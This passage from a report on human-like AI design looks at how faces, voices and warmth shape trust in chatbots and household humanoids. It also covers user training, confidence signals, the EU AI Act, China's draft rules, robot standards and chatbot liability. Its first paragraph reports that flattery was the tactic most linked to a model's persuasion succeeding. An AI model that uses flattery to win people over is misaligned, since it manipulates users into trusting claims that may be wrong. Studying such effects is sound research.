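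Feedback taught people how much to trust each model in general, but they remained poor at judging its individual claims. Whatever a model's record, its final argument was sometimes true and sometimes false, and true arguments were more persuasive than false ones only when people were already confident in their own answer. Feedback on past answers may therefore do little to help people notice the occasional mistake by a system that is usually right. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion, so there is reason to be wary of a friendly manner even in text.

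Ordinary use gives people too little feedback about rare errors. If a humanoid robot does 5% of its chores wrong, an owner who inspects ten chores has a 60% chance of seeing no errors. She would have to inspect 45 to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one. Training can show people more failures in less time, including ones that would be dangerous to discover at home.

Learning about failures doesn't guarantee better decisions, though. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught people which kinds of questions a language model tends to get wrong. This helped people predict the model's errors, but it didn't make people and model more accurate when working together. One possible reason is that someone who suspects an answer is wrong may still not know the right one. An owner who sees a robot heading for the wrong bottle,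 by contrast, may only need to stop it.

General training in AI may not be enough to protect users from its errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 doctors completed a 20-hour AI literacy course and then diagnosed fictional patients, with the option of using ChatGPT. Doctors given a version with deliberate errors did worse than those given a version without them. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without removing it.

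None of these trials tested training with a human-like robot. A suitable course for owners of a household humanoid would show them which kinds of chores it gets wrong and what it can do without a remote operator, and would have them practise stopping it.

### Reasons to keep human-like design

Removing faces and voices would also remove their benefits. A patient who struggles to read a leaflet can ask an avatar to explain an operation aloud. Schömbs and colleagues suggest that a robot's movements could also convey information to people with limited literacy.

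Human-like design can also keep people engaged. In the six-country experiment, people wrote more messages to the most human-like chatbot than to the plainest one (d = 0.25). This could be useful in teaching or care, where people benefit only if they keep taking part, although longer conversations don't always improve learning or health. A plainer design can put people off. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026), a review, cites evidence that people found gender-neutral voice agents less usable and likeable, and were less willing to adopt them.

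People can also lose out by not using a reliable system. Berger and colleagues found that people often reject good advice, so a friendly voice that made them more willing to take it could prevent more errors than it causes. But the same voice would do harm if a company later used it for a task the system did badly.

Human-like cues don't have to mislead people about ability. In the periscope experiment by Carter and colleagues, a tone of voice that signalled uncertainty helped people use advice well. The six-country experiment also suggests that people can find a chatbot more human and engaging without thinking it more competent. Designers may therefore be able to keep the benefits of a warm voice while adding accurate signals of confidence.

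Nobody has yet adequately tested a language-model avatar or humanoid that combines human-like features with accurate confidence signals. An experimenter could compare four versions of the same adviser, with or without a face and voice, and with or without accurate confidence signals for each answer. If the benefits of both are compatible, adding the signals to the human-like version should lead people to accept fewer wrong answers but just as many right ones, while staying equally engaged. If people respond to the face and ignore the signals, designers may have to choose between engagement and safety.

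### What laws and standards require

Laws on human-like AI mostly require companies to disclose that a system is AI, not what it can do. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to inform people that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for this requirement. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), a study in which people generally enjoyed a human-like chatbot, similarly recommends making a system's "bot-ness" explicit.

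Such notices can prevent a patient from mistaking a chatbot for a nurse, but they don't show how often the chatbot gets a dose wrong. They might even increase trust among people who expect machines to be more accurate than humans. The participants in the drone and evacuation experiments already knew they were dealing with robots.

Article 14 of the AI Act is more relevant to perceived competence. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. But the experiments with warnings suggest that knowing a system can make errors often doesn't help people find them. A provider would do better to test whether overseers reject wrong output and still accept correct output.

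The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for most of these high-risk rules too, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. Rules for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, would apply by December 2027 at the latest.

The Act also doesn't require the owner of a household humanoid to learn how it fails. A robot isn't high-risk under the Act merely because it looks human. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with suitable competence and training, but this duty doesn't apply to people who use AI for personal purposes.

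China has paid more attention to human-like design itself. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. The draft required providers to tell users clearly that they were dealing with AI, remind them if they showed signs of dependence, and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. These provisions address emotional dependence and the risk of mistaking AI for a person, but a user who received every reminder could still overestimate the system's competence, for example in medicine.

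Safety standards for robots deal mainly with physical hazards. ISO 13482, for example, covers personal care robots. In 2025, work began on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that must actively balance to stay upright, such as walking humanoids. These robots can fall when they lose power, so a supervisor who notices an error in time may still cause an accident by pressing the stop button. A standard can make stopping safer and limit the damage from a mistake, but a robot that meets it may look more capable than it is.

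Liability gives companies a more direct reason to prevent errors. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. If other courts take the tribunal's view, a company will be liable for what its chatbot tells customers, even if it gives the chatbot a name and a face.
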